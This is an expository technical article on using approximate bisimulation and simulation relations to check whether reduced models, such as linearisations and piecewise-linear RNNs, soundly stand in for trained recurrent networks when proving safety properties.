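# Approximate bisimulation between trained recurrent networks and reduced dynamical models

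## What a simplified account of a network needs before it can support a proof

Approximate bisimulation is a relation between two dynamical systems in which each can match every transition of the other while keeping their outputs within a fixed distance. Control theorists developed it in the 2000s so that engineers could draw conclusions about a large system by studying a smaller one. People who study recurrent neural networks similarly explain a trained network by pointing to a much simpler system that behaves like it, and they would like to use the simpler system to reason about the network. Whether that reasoning is justified depends on what they have established about how the two systems are related.

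### Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is a neural network with feedback. It carries a list of numbers, its state, from each moment to the next. In discrete time two equations describe it:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = G(h(t)).

Here h is the state, u the external input, y the output, and F the trained update rule. A starting state and a sequence of inputs determine a sequence of states, called a trajectory. Many networks built for neuroscience run in continuous time instead. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) uses the common form dx/dt = −x + Wr + Ju with r = tanh(x), where x is the state, W holds the weights between units, and J holds the weights from the inputs. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

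A network with a single unit can illustrate the remaining terms. Let h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)), and let the output be the state itself. With zero input and a starting state of 0.1, the state goes to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854, and eventually settles at 0.958. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. With zero input, this network has three fixed points: −0.958, 0 and 0.958. The outer two are attractors, meaning that the network returns to them from nearby states. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here every positive state is in the basin of 0.958 and every negative state is in the basin of −0.958, so the fixed point at 0 is the boundary between them.

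The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state, and it describes how a small displacement grows or shrinks in one step. With one unit, it is the slope of F, which is 2 at the middle fixed point, where displacements double, and about 0.17 at the outer two, where they shrink to about a sixth of their size. With many units, a fixed point attracts if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 (in continuous time, negative real part). A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others.

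A piecewise-linear map updates the state by a different linear rule, plus a constant, in each of several regions. Replacing tanh(2h) with 2h, cut off at −1 and 1, gives a map with three pieces and fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, are exactly piecewise linear. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that traces the boundaries between basins in such networks.

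### What a dynamical explanation asserts, and the usual evidence for it

A dynamical explanation is a claim about a network in these terms. For the one-unit network, the claim would be that it stores one choice by settling into one of two attractors, and that a strong pulse moves it from one basin to the other. For example, a pulse of −3 takes the state from 0.958 to −0.795, after which it settles at −0.958. A reduced model is the simpler system that replaces the network in the explanation, which might be a two-position switch or a linear system around each attractor.

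The classic example is Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012). They trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Three input channels carried brief pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs had to keep the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. A numerical search, started from 600 states the network had visited while running, found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and saddles lay between them. Sussillo and Barak supported this account with three-dimensional plots of the trajectories and with a perturbation test. As they raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle until the memory flipped.

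For another network, which had to output the average of the last two pulses, they substituted a succession of linear systems and compared the two after single pulses. The mean squared errors were 0.074 and 0.0067 for the two stored values. For a third network, a sine-wave generator, they checked that the linear part of the dynamics was at least twice as large as the quadratic part along all 51 trajectories. That makes it plausible that the linear part drives the oscillation, but the neglected quadratic part could still be half as large as the linear part, which is a lot if the goal is to bound the error.

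Good performance on a task is limited evidence for a simplified account of a network, because networks can do the same task with different fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks on the three-bit task with a penalty whenever the new network's activity could linearly predict that of an ordinary one. One of the resulting networks had no fixed points that stabilised the output states. Another had a fixed point at each of the eight corners, but none was an attractor. Both still did the task, with slight imperfections in the output. They are exceptions to the common view, repeated in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), that networks trained on the same task end up with the same layout of fixed points however much their weights differ. An explanation in terms of eight attractors may therefore be right for one network and wrong for another, so one has to check it against the network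 in question.

### Safety properties

One thing we may want to know about a network is whether it satisfies a safety property, which requires that its outputs never enter a specified unsafe set. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) formulates this as checking whether the set of all outputs the system can reach intersects the unsafe set. The requirement may also have a time limit, as in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which considers trajectories that must stay out of an unsafe set for a given number of steps.

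Suppose that the one-unit network's stored bit is +1 and that its inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Once the state is at least 0.7, the output can never fall below 0.7. The update increases with both the state and the input, so the lowest possible next state is tanh(2 × 0.7 − 0.5) = tanh(0.9), which is about 0.716. This is again above 0.7, so the same bound holds at every later step. The argument covers infinitely many input sequences, of any length, which no finite number of simulations could do.

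Such a simple argument isn't possible for a network with hundreds of units. Software can propagate a whole set of states through the network, overestimating the set where necessary, but the computation grows with the number of variables, and Girard and Pappas remarked that progress on continuous systems had been limited to small dimensions. A reduced model with two or three variables is therefore attractive both for its clarity and because one could carry out the proof on it, provided that the result also held for the network.

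### Why a good fit does not carry the proof across

Suppose an investigator explains the one-unit network, near its upper attractor, by the linear system

g(t+1) = 0.958 + 0.166 (g(t) − 0.958) + 0.083 u(t),

which is what the Jacobian and the corresponding derivative for the input give. If both systems start at 0.958 and receive the same inputs, of any pattern but never larger than 0.1 in size, their outputs stay within 0.002 of each other. By ordinary standards the fit is excellent.

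It is easy to prove that the linear model keeps its stored bit when inputs range from −1 to 1. An input shifts the state by at most 0.083, and each step multiplies earlier shifts by 0.166, so the total deviation never exceeds 0.083/(1 − 0.166), or about 0.1. The model's output therefore always stays above 0.85. But the network can lose the bit. Three inputs of −1 in a row take it to 0.724, then 0.419, then −0.160, and from there it settles at −0.958. The proof is correct for the linear model, but that model resembles the network only where the investigator checked. A perturbation test with single pulses of −1 would not have revealed this failure, since the network recovers after one or even two such pulses.

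García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem on a larger scale in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*. In their example, a model fitted around only one of a system's two attractors reproduces the recorded trajectory but lacks the second attractor and predicts the wrong response to a new input. They also point out that recordings made without input contain no information about how strongly input acts on the system. In the one-unit network, changing the weight on u to any value would leave the zero-input trajectories unchanged. García Alanis and colleagues conclude that no finite collection of metrics can establish equivalence over every state and input.

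Fitting the hidden states as well as the outputs does not fix this. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated current and voltage from the standard equations of a nerve cell, then tried to decode the cell's hidden variables from the models. The decoding explained over 99 per cent of the variance in one fast variable, but the rate of change that the models implied for that variable agreed poorly with the true equations on the same samples. This is partly because an error in the decoded value is divided by the variable's time constant when it enters the rate of change, so a small error in a fast variable produces a large error in its rate of change.

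A simplified model can perform either worse or better than the original network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports both outcomes in Transformers, which lack this kind of recurrence. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar data than on tests of systematic generalisation, sometimes failing where the original succeeded and sometimes doing better than the original. The second outcome is worse for a safety argument, because the simplified version then looks well behaved where the network is not.

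Even if the reduced model's next state has been checked for every state and input and never differs from the network's by more than 0.001, the two can still diverge over time. That bound would be enough for a network without feedback, but in a recurrent network the error from one step carries into the next. For example, suppose the network has one unit and no input and follows h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), while the model follows g(t+1) = tanh(2g(t)) − 0.001, and both start at 0.0004. After one step the network is at 0.0008 and the model is at −0.0002, on the other side of the basin boundary. The distance then roughly doubles at each step, and after fifteen steps the network is close to 0.96 and the model close to −0.96. If the weight were 0.5 instead of 2, each step would at least halve the inherited error, and the gap could never exceed 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + … = 0.002. The one-step error is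 the same in both cases because it measures only how well the model fits the network, not how much the network amplifies or shrinks small differences.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, report that linear models around the fixed points of an ordinarily trained network drift away from the network when run for many steps. To score these models, they had to reset them to the network's true state before every step, which does not measure accumulated error. They also trained a network jointly with a linear model that switches between fixed points, and this model followed whole held-out trials closely. That is much stronger evidence of fit, though it is still an average over the trials they ran.

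The Hartman–Grobman theorem is sometimes cited to justify linearisation. It guarantees that a network and its linear approximation behave in qualitatively the same way near a fixed point, provided no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between shrinking and growing. It does not give the size of the neighbourhood in which this holds, or the distance between the two outputs. It also often does not apply to memories that can take a continuous range of values, because they rely on directions in which displacements neither shrink nor grow.

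### From fit to soundness

A reduced model is a sound abstraction of a network if a property proved on the model, with a stated margin, also holds for the network. This requires a bound on the gap between the two outputs that covers every starting state and input sequence the property concerns, at all later times. If the bound were 0.05 and the model's output provably stayed above 0.85, the network's output would stay above 0.80. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) offers reduced models for analysing a network's dynamical motifs with mathematical rigour. Without such a bound, the analysis is rigorous only for the reduced model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, makes the same point about simplified stand-ins for AI models, noting that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in have learned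 only that they could find none there.

The bound requires a provable relation between the trained recurrent network and the reduced model. The tools for defining and proving one come from computer science, where people who verify programs had long needed to replace large systems with small ones. If every output sequence of system A is also a possible output sequence of system B, then B can reach everything A can, so if B is safe, A is too. Girard and Pappas note that checking this for whole sequences is infeasible for most systems with infinitely many states. Computer scientists therefore turned to relations they could check one step at a time: simulation, in which B can match every move of A, and bisimulation, in which each can match the other.

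In their original form, these relations require identical outputs. That requirement suits programs, but a tanh network and a linear model will almost never meet it. In a paper published in 2007, Girard and Pappas put a metric on the outputs and required only that they remain within a chosen distance of each other. The exact relations are the special case where that distance is zero. *Approximate Bisimulation* presents the framework as a bridge between computer science and control theory, and applies it to verification, layered controller design, and the replacement of continuous systems with discrete ones. These applications don't include trained recurrent networks, so the first task is to write a network and its reduced model in a form to which the definitions apply.

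## Writing the network and the reduced model as comparable systems

### Metric transition systems

Girard and Pappas state their definitions for transition systems, which can describe computer programs, differential equations and neural networks. A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of labels, a rule that specifies which states can follow each state under each label, a set of initial states, a set of observations, and a map that assigns an observation to every state. A metric transition system also has a distance between any two states and between any two observations.

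A trained recurrent network fits this format with the vectors h as states, the allowed inputs as labels, and the readout G as the observation map. State h leads to state h′ under input u exactly when h′ = F(h, u). The weights determine F and G, but the initial states, the allowed inputs and the distance between outputs have to come from the claim under investigation. For example, if the claim is that the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)) keeps a stored +1, the initial states are the numbers from 0.7 to 1, the labels are the numbers from −0.5 to 0.5, the observation is the state itself, and the distance between two observations is their absolute difference.

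Two systems are comparable if they have the same labels and the same observations. Their states can be different, so one can compare a 1,000-unit network with a two-variable model. But the model must accept every input that the network accepts, and its observation map must produce the same kind of output. Girard and Pappas also assume that every state has at least one successor. A linear model used only near a fixed point fails this assumption if its state can leave that neighbourhood and no rule specifies what happens next. Every initial state of the network also needs a counterpart among the model's initial states, which usually requires a map from network states to reduced states.

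The labels here are inputs, whereas Girard and Pappas use elapsed time as the label when they turn a differential equation with an unknown input into a transition system. With time as the label, one state can have many successors after the same time, one for each input that might have acted, so a model could match the network's move while receiving a different input. That is enough for some safety arguments, but an explanation of how a network responds to its inputs should hold when both systems receive the same ones, and using inputs as labels enforces this. The framework defines no distance between labels, so 0.5 and 0.5001 are different labels. A model that works with rounded inputs must therefore accept the exact input and round it inside its own update.

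The network and the reduced model also need the same output timing. Some authors read the output from the state before the current input acts, and others from the state after it acts. If a network and its model follow different conventions, their outputs will be one step apart even if the two are otherwise identical. Whenever a pulse flipped a stored bit, one output would be +1 and the other −1 for a step, so no bound below 2 on their difference could hold.

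### Linear systems around fixed and slow points

Sussillo and Barak find fixed points by minimising a measure of speed. In discrete time, with the input held constant at u, it is

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²,

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero only at fixed points. But a search can also stop at a local minimum where q is small and not zero, which Sussillo and Barak call a slow point. Around any point h\* that the search returns, the linearised system is

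g(t+1) = h\* + v + J (g(t) − h\*) + B (u(t) − u\*).

Here J is the Jacobian, B is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, u\* is the constant input used in the search, and v = F(h\*, u\*) − h\* is the remaining movement, which is zero at a fixed point.

Sussillo and Barak give two conditions for a linearisation to be useful. For a displacement from h\*, the linear term should be larger than v and larger than the quadratic term that the linearisation omits. Small displacements from a fixed point meet both conditions. Around a slow point, the displacement has to be large enough to meet the first condition and small enough to meet the second, so the usable region is a kind of ring. Neither condition bounds the one-step mismatch, which is the largest difference between the two systems' next states when both start from the same state and receive the same input.

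They keep slow points on the grounds that v is negligible on the time scale on which the network operates. A safety property without a time limit has no such time scale, so the drift matters. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀv, where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ denotes the transpose, and it is zero at a local minimum. If v is not zero there, J must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. With the input held at u\*, the linearised system then moves by |v| in the direction of v at every step, for ever.

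Under a constant input of −0.6, the one-unit network has no upper fixed point, but it has a slow point at 0.741, where the state falls by 0.034 per step and the slope of the update is exactly 1. The linearised model there is g(t+1) = g(t) − 0.034. If both start at the slow point, the network is at 0.631 and the model at 0.640 after three steps, but after eight steps the network is at −0.22 and the model at 0.47. The network then settles near −0.99, while the model keeps falling by 0.034 per step, past −1. So a linearisation at a slow point can describe the state's passage near that point, but only as part of a larger system with a rule for switching out of the linearisation.

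Fixed points depend on the input. In the same example, the network's upper fixed point vanishes once a constant input falls below about −0.533. Sussillo and Barak's 200-unit sine-wave generator received one of 51 constant inputs, which set the frequency. They found a fixed point for each input, and none of these existed under any other input. A list of fixed points is therefore valid for only one constant input, and the input term B describes only small departures from that input.

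This analysis produces a collection of local linear systems. Combining them into one system requires a rule for which applies at each state. When Smith and colleagues tested ordinary linearisation, they used the linear system around the point nearest to the network's current state. With that rule, the one-unit network's three fixed points at zero input give a complete system. Between −0.479 and 0.479, the model is g(t+1) = 2g(t) + u(t). Above 0.479, it is the linear system around 0.958 from the last section, and below −0.479 it is the mirror image. The combined system accepts any input, produces an output and always has a next state.

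Adding the missing switching rule lets us compare the reduced model with the network, but the model is still a poor account of it. With zero input, the model sends a state just below 0.479 to 0.958 in the next step and a state just above it to 0.878, while the network sends both to about 0.743. This jump also takes the model outside the class that Girard and Pappas call regular, in which the next state must vary continuously with the current one. The model's response to input is worse. A sustained input must be below about −4.8 to dislodge the model's stored +1, whereas the network loses it below −0.533.

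Each of the linear systems for Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network has 1,000 variables, as many as the network, so they don't reduce its dimension. Their figures plot the states in three dimensions, along the directions in which activity varied most, but the input pulses act mainly along other directions. A model that kept only the three plotted coordinates would leave out most of the input's direct effect. Two network states with the same three coordinates could also evolve differently, and then those coordinates would not determine their own future values. To reduce the network properly, one would need to describe what happens to the discarded coordinates or bound their effect.

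The remaining gap is that a search starting only from states the network visited during the task may miss fixed points. Such a search also doesn't show that the linear systems are adequate at states the network could reach under other allowed inputs.

### Training the expansion points together with the network

Smith and colleagues proposed in 2021 to learn the switching rule. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system has a state a(t) of its own and a second neural network E, the expansion network, which chooses the point to linearise around. Each step has two parts:

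e = E(a(t)),  a(t+1) = e + J(e) (a(t) − e) + B(e) (u(t) − u\*).

J(e) and B(e) are the recurrent network's derivatives at e. Training minimises four terms together: the network's error on the task, the model's error on the task, the squared distance between the model's state and the network's, and the squared distance between e and F(e, u\*). The last term pushes e towards a fixed point.

This supplies most of what the older analysis lacks. The model runs on its own, accepts the same inputs as the network and uses the same readout. Its state has the same dimension as the network's, so the map between the two states can be the identity, and both systems can start from the same state.

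The formula omits the drift v, so it is a true linearisation only where e is a fixed point. Training makes v small on average over the states visited, and any remaining drift contributes directly to the one-step mismatch. Omitting v would change the outcome at the slow point of the one-unit network, because with e = 0.741 and the input held at u\* = −0.6, the model's state would stay at 0.741 for ever.

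Despite its name, the model is also not fully linear. Each step is linear for a given e, but a neural network computes e from the current state, and J(e) changes with e. If e can vary continuously, the whole update is a nonlinear function with as many variables as the original network, and it may be no easier to prove things about. Proofs become easier when E returns only a few distinct points, or points that all give the same linear system. Smith and colleagues report such a case for a model trained on recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every time step of every trial they examined, so one linear system described the learned dynamics on all of those trials.

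Another limitation is that joint training changes the network. On the three-bit memory task, Smith and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network of 100 gated recurrent units and continued training it jointly with the model. The arrangement of its fixed points changed to one with eight marginally stable points. At each of these, typically two or three eigenvalues were within 0.025 of 1, so differences along the corresponding directions would fade slowly at best. Joint training made no dramatic difference on their other two tasks. The method therefore suits someone who is still free to choose the network, since the model may not describe a network that is already in use.

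### Piecewise-linear networks

Since then, much of the work has gone into networks that are piecewise linear from the start, so that nobody has to choose expansion points. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, introduced a version with very few nonlinear units. Its update is

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W φ(z(t)) + b,

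where z has M coordinates, A is a diagonal matrix, W is a full one and b is a constant vector. The function φ leaves the first M − P coordinates alone and applies rectification to the last P. The signs of those P coordinates therefore divide the state space into at most 2^P regions. Within a region the update is exactly z(t+1) = (A + WD) z(t) + b, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each rectified unit that is off and a 1 everywhere else.

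The switching rule is part of the network here and covers every state. Neighbouring pieces agree on their common boundary, so there are no jumps like the one at 0.479. Fixed points also no longer require a numerical search. If I − A − WD is invertible, the only candidate in a region is (I − A − WD)⁻¹b, which Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a real fixed point if it lies in that region and a virtual one if it doesn't. They note that most are virtual. With ten rectified units there are 1,024 regions, and checking all of them is feasible. The number doubles with each further unit, so for large P they recommend a heuristic search instead, which doesn't guarantee finding every fixed point.

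The cut-off version of the one-unit network from the last section is an example of an almost-linear network, with one linear and two rectified coordinates. If x is the stored value, the two rectified coordinates hold 2x + 1 and 2x − 1, and the next x is −1 + max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1). Only three of the four sign patterns occur, because 2x − 1 cannot be positive while 2x + 1 is negative. Each of the three regions contains one real fixed point.

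The original formula has no input. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) adds a term Cu(t) for memory tasks, where C is a trained matrix. Under a constant input u, the candidate fixed point becomes (I − A − WD)⁻¹(b + Cu). It moves in a straight line as the input grows and stops being a fixed point when it leaves its region. The disappearance of an attractor therefore follows from a formula, whereas the tanh network required a separate calculation. But the added input acts outside the nonlinearity, while in tanh(2h + u) it acts inside. Taking 2h(t) + u(t) as the state of the tanh network moves its input outside too, so the two forms match. The output then comes from the state after the input has acted.

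Brändle and colleagues extend the construction to continuous time, with dz/dt = Az + Wφ(z) + b. Inside a region the solution is a sum of exponentials plus a constant, so they compute it directly instead of integrating in small steps. Finding when the trajectory crosses into another region is harder, so they wrote a root-finding algorithm, based on interval arithmetic, that locates the first crossing rather than a later one. Using the continuous-time model would remove one mismatch when the original network also runs in continuous time. However, the equation has no input term, so it gives a transition system whose labels are elapsed times. For a network with inputs, one would have to add an input term and specify how the input varies between sampling times.

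### Models reduced from a network and models fitted to data

Brenner and colleagues and Brändle and colleagues fit piecewise-linear networks to time series. The piecewise-linear network is itself the trained object, so its regions and fixed points describe it exactly. Approximation arises only when one compares the network with the process that produced the data. To explain an existing tanh network this way, one would have to train an almost-linear network on the tanh network's trajectories. The almost-linear network would then be a reduced model, and its exact formulas would not show how far it is from the tanh network.

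The almost-linear network usually has internal coordinates that correspond to nothing in the original, and their starting values still have to be chosen. In Tamura and Tanaka's memory tasks, the output coordinates start at the stored bits, and the rest start at random values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. A normal distribution is unbounded, so for a proof one would replace it with a bounded set of allowed starting values.

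The transitions in the definition must be those of the free-running model, however it was trained. In a common training method called teacher forcing, the training program overwrites part of the model's state with the true data at regular intervals to stop errors from building up. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, point out that the resulting loss does not measure how the model behaves when it runs freely. They took almost-linear networks that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and tuned them further to assign higher probability to short windows of data. The networks then fit held-out windows better, but their long-run behaviour got worse, with nearby trajectories converging too strongly.

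Tamura and Tanaka (October 2026) study how to reduce a piecewise-linear network to a smaller one. They start with a trained network of 20 coordinates, ten of them rectified, and record the regions it visits and the transitions between them as a graph with one node per visited region. They then make rectified units linear, one at a time. Each change removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side of it. They do not merge two regions that each contain a fixed point, because a region with a single non-degenerate linear rule can contain at most one. A model that keeps Q fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions and at least ⌈log₂ Q⌉ rectified units.

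The three-region example shows what the rule prevents. Suppose we make the second rectified coordinate linear, so that the next x is −1 + max(0, 2x + 1) − (2x − 1). For x above −0.5 this is 1, and for x below −0.5 it is −2x, which is greater than 1 and so maps to 1 in the following step. Every starting value ends at 1, so the final value no longer holds any memory of the starting one. The original map has three fixed points, so it already had the smallest possible number of regions.

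Even a permitted merger changes the dynamics, so Tamura and Tanaka retrain the smaller network, phasing in the linear units and using the parent network's trajectories as a guide. For two-bit memory with four rectified units, this produced a working minimal model in about 92 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent when they trained networks of that size directly. For three bits and six units, the figures were 78 and 29 per cent. For two of the chaotic systems they tried, retraining succeeded in only 8 and 15 per cent of cases, compared with 3 and 0 per cent for direct training.

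These are good results for finding compact networks, but they don't show that a compact network is a faithful reduction of its parent. Tamura and Tanaka compare the memory networks' fixed points with an ideal grid, in which every coordinate is −1, 0 or 1. The retrained three-bit networks recovered about 41 per cent of the saddles on that grid, and their parents 28 per cent. If the retrained networks had kept their parents' saddles, the two figures would be about the same. The retrained networks matched the ideal grid more closely than their parents did, but they generally made more errors on the task.

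The graph itself lacks several parts of the definition needed for a reduced model, although it is finite and easy to check exhaustively. Its edges record only transitions that occurred on sampled trajectories, while a proof needs an edge for every possible transition. The edges also have no input labels. Each node stands for a whole region, which may extend to infinity, so no single output can represent it within a fixed distance unless one first restricts the region to states that the network can reach. Inputs also add nodes. An ideal two-bit memory has nine fixed points at zero input, but the best-supported size among reduced graphs with four rectified units was 12 nodes, because pulses can drive the state through regions without a fixed point.

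A more drastic reduction appears in Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*. They start from DynaMix, a pretrained model with about 10,000 parameters, which combines several almost-linear networks to continue a time series it has not met before. They replace its nonlinear parts one after another until two parameters remain, and under one further assumption a single parameter α. The final model finds the point in the given series nearest to its current state, takes the point that came after it, and adds α times the current distance from the nearest point:

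z(t+1) = c′ + α (z(t) − c),

where c is the nearest point and c′ its successor. The given series is part of this system's description, so a comparison with DynaMix would have to supply the same series to both.

Hemmer and colleagues judge each simplification by how well the resulting model reconstructs the systems behind the data, and report that performance largely held up and sometimes improved. This criterion compares each model with those systems, so two models can score equally well and still behave differently from each other. Hemmer and colleagues also prove that for α between 0 and 1 the state never moves further from the given series than it already is. A similar guarantee would be useful for DynaMix, but the reconstruction scores don't provide a bound that would let us extend the result to it.

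## Choosing the relation to prove

### Exact simulation and bisimulation

To prove that a network and its reduced model are related, one specifies a set R of pairs (h, g), where h is a network state and g a model state, and checks that R meets certain conditions. In an exact simulation of the network by the model, every pair in R must satisfy two:

1. h and g have the same output.
2. For every transition of the network from h to h′ under an input u, the model has a transition from g to some g′ under the same u, and (h′, g′) is again in R.

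The model simulates the network if some such R pairs every initial state of the network with an initial state of the model. The new pair in condition 2 is also in R, so it and every later pair meet both conditions. Checking single steps therefore covers trajectories of any length.

A bisimulation, a notion due to the computer scientists Robin Milner and David Park, adds the reverse requirement on the same R:

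3. For every transition of the model from g to g′ under u, the network has a transition from h to some h′ under u, and (h′, g′) is again in R.

The two systems are bisimilar if R also gives every initial state of the model a partner among the network's initial states.

Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose system A outputs 0 for two steps while undecided, then moves to +1 or −1 and stays there. System B can do the same, but its first step can also take it to a committed state, which outputs 0 and can only lead to +1. B can simulate A by never using the committed state, and A can match B's committed state by staying undecided and then moving to +1. But they are not bisimilar. If B moves to the committed state, A can only respond by moving to its undecided state. A can then move to −1, which B cannot match. A bisimulation has to preserve the outcomes that are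 still possible at each step, as well as the outputs.

### Allowing a fixed error

The approximate versions keep the conditions on transitions and initial states but change condition 1, where Girard and Pappas require the outputs of h and g to be at most ε apart.

The contracting example from the first section shows what a proof looks like. The network is h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t)), the model is g(t+1) = tanh(0.5g(t)) − 0.001, and each system outputs its state. Let R contain all pairs with |h − g| ≤ 0.002. Condition 1 holds with ε = 0.002. In one step, the existing difference shrinks to at most 0.001 and the model's offset adds at most 0.001, so the new pair is still in R. Each state has exactly one successor in its system, so this proves both conditions 2 and 3.

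If the weight is 2 instead of 0.5, the same R fails because it contains the pair (0, −0.002), whose successor (0, −0.005) is outside R. R must contain only pairs whose outputs stay close, rather than all pairs whose outputs are currently close. Finding such a set is the hard part of the proof.

Some papers use a looser condition on inputs. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) allows the two matching transitions to have different labels. Under that definition, the network tanh(2h + u) and the model tanh(2g − u) are bisimilar with precision 0 whenever the allowed inputs are symmetric around zero, because the model can match the network's response to 0.5 by receiving −0.5. Yet from the same state, the model gives the wrong response to every nonzero input.

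### The ordering of distances

Girard and Pappas also turn these relations into distances between systems. The simulation distance from the network to the model is the smallest precision with which the model simulates the network (strictly, the greatest lower bound of such precisions), and the bisimulation distance is defined likewise. They compare these with two simpler distances. The reachability distance is how far an output that the network can produce may lie from the nearest output that the model can produce. The trajectory distance, which they call the language distance, compares whole output sequences under the same inputs and takes the largest gap at any time. The four are ordered:

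reachability ≤ trajectory ≤ simulation ≤ bisimulation.

The first inequality holds because, if every network trajectory has a model trajectory within ε of it at all times, then any output the network reaches is within ε of the model's output at the same time. For the second, suppose the model simulates the network with precision ε. For any network trajectory, starting the model at the partner of the network's initial state and applying condition 2 at each step gives a model trajectory that stays within ε of the network's. The last inequality holds because every bisimulation relation is also a simulation relation.

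All three inequalities can be strict. A system that outputs +1, −1, +1, … and one that outputs −1, +1, −1, … reach the same outputs, so their reachability distance is 0, but their trajectory distance is 2. Now let C be a system whose first step determines whether it will go to +1 or −1, while its output is still 0. C has exactly the same output sequences as system A above, but it cannot simulate A with any precision below 2, because after the first step A can still go to whichever value C cannot. A and B have simulation distance 0 in both directions but bisimulation distance 2.

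To prove a safety property, we need only the reachability distance, but we can bound only the simulation distance by checking single steps. The simulation distance may be too large to support a true conclusion, as with A and C.

A simulation distance of zero provably implies an exact simulation when both systems are regular, but a counterexample shows that this doesn't hold for systems in general. For a model that isn't regular, such as one that switches to the linear system around the nearest fixed point, it is safer to state the precision of a particular relation R than to rely on the distance.

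### Chains of models

An explanation may go through several stages, for example from a tanh network to an almost-linear network, then to a finite graph. If the almost-linear network simulates the tanh network with precision 0.05, and the graph simulates the almost-linear network with precision 0.03, then the graph simulates the tanh network with precision 0.08. The proof relates a tanh state to a graph node whenever some almost-linear state is related to both. Each move of the tanh network then has a matching move in the almost-linear network, which has a matching move in the graph, and the total output error is at most the sum of the two errors.

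Unlike exact simulation, simulation with a fixed precision is not transitive. For example, if three systems have constant outputs 0, 0.05 and 0.10, the first and second are within 0.05 of each other, as are the second and third, but the first and third are 0.10 apart. For the same reason, approximate bisimilarity doesn't sort trained networks into classes that share a mechanism. If two networks are each approximately bisimilar to the same reduced model with precision ε, they are approximately bisimilar to each other with precision 2ε. If the model only simulates both networks, this doesn't establish how close they are to each other, because each may use a different part of the model's behaviour.

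Precisions can also be combined when two systems run side by side. Girard and Pappas show that approximations of the parts give an approximation of the whole, provided that both parts take the same labels at the same time. Their result doesn't cover parts that feed their outputs into each other, so it doesn't justify dividing a recurrent network into interacting modules and reducing them separately.

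### Deterministic systems and their starting states

In Girard and Pappas's terms, a system is deterministic if it has a single initial state and each state has at most one successor under each input. For two such systems, the trajectory, simulation and bisimulation distances are equal. Examples like A, B and C depend on one system having to allow for a later choice in the other, which cannot arise when the input determines each transition. Let R be the set of all state pairs that the two systems reach when they run in parallel under the same inputs. If their outputs stay within ε of each other under every input sequence, R meets all three conditions.

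A trained network and a linear or piecewise-linear model are both deterministic once their starting states are specified, so proving them approximately bisimilar means bounding the gap between their outputs for every input sequence and at all times. This is the bound required of a sound abstraction in the first section. The reachability distance can still be smaller, as the two alternating systems show.

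When the systems can start from a set of states, the definition lets us choose each state's partner, so they can be approximately bisimilar even if they separate when started from the same state. For example, the network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) and the model g(t+1) = tanh(2g(t)) − 0.001 end up at opposite attractors when both start at 0.0004, as in the first section. But if both may start anywhere from −1 to 1, they are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.002. The model's basin boundary is at 0.001 instead of 0, so we pair the network's states with model states shifted to match. The network state 0.0004 is paired with a model state of about 0.0014, and both systems then go to the upper attractor.

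This relation supports claims about all the behavior the network can produce from its set of starting states, but it doesn't justify predicting what the network will do from a particular state by starting the model at the corresponding reduced state. That prediction requires fixing in advance which reduced state is paired with each network state, usually through the map from network states to reduced states, and proving the bound for those pairs.

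Trajectory distance and simulation distance can differ again when there are several starting states, because a simulation must assign each starting state a partner before any input arrives, while trajectory distance allows a different partner for every input sequence.

### Which direction preserves which property

Many reduced models are nondeterministic because they include an unknown disturbance or because one node represents many network states. For these models, the direction of the relation matters. If the model simulates the network with precision ε, every network trajectory stays within ε of some model trajectory. So if the model's outputs never come within ε of an unsafe set, the network's outputs never enter it.

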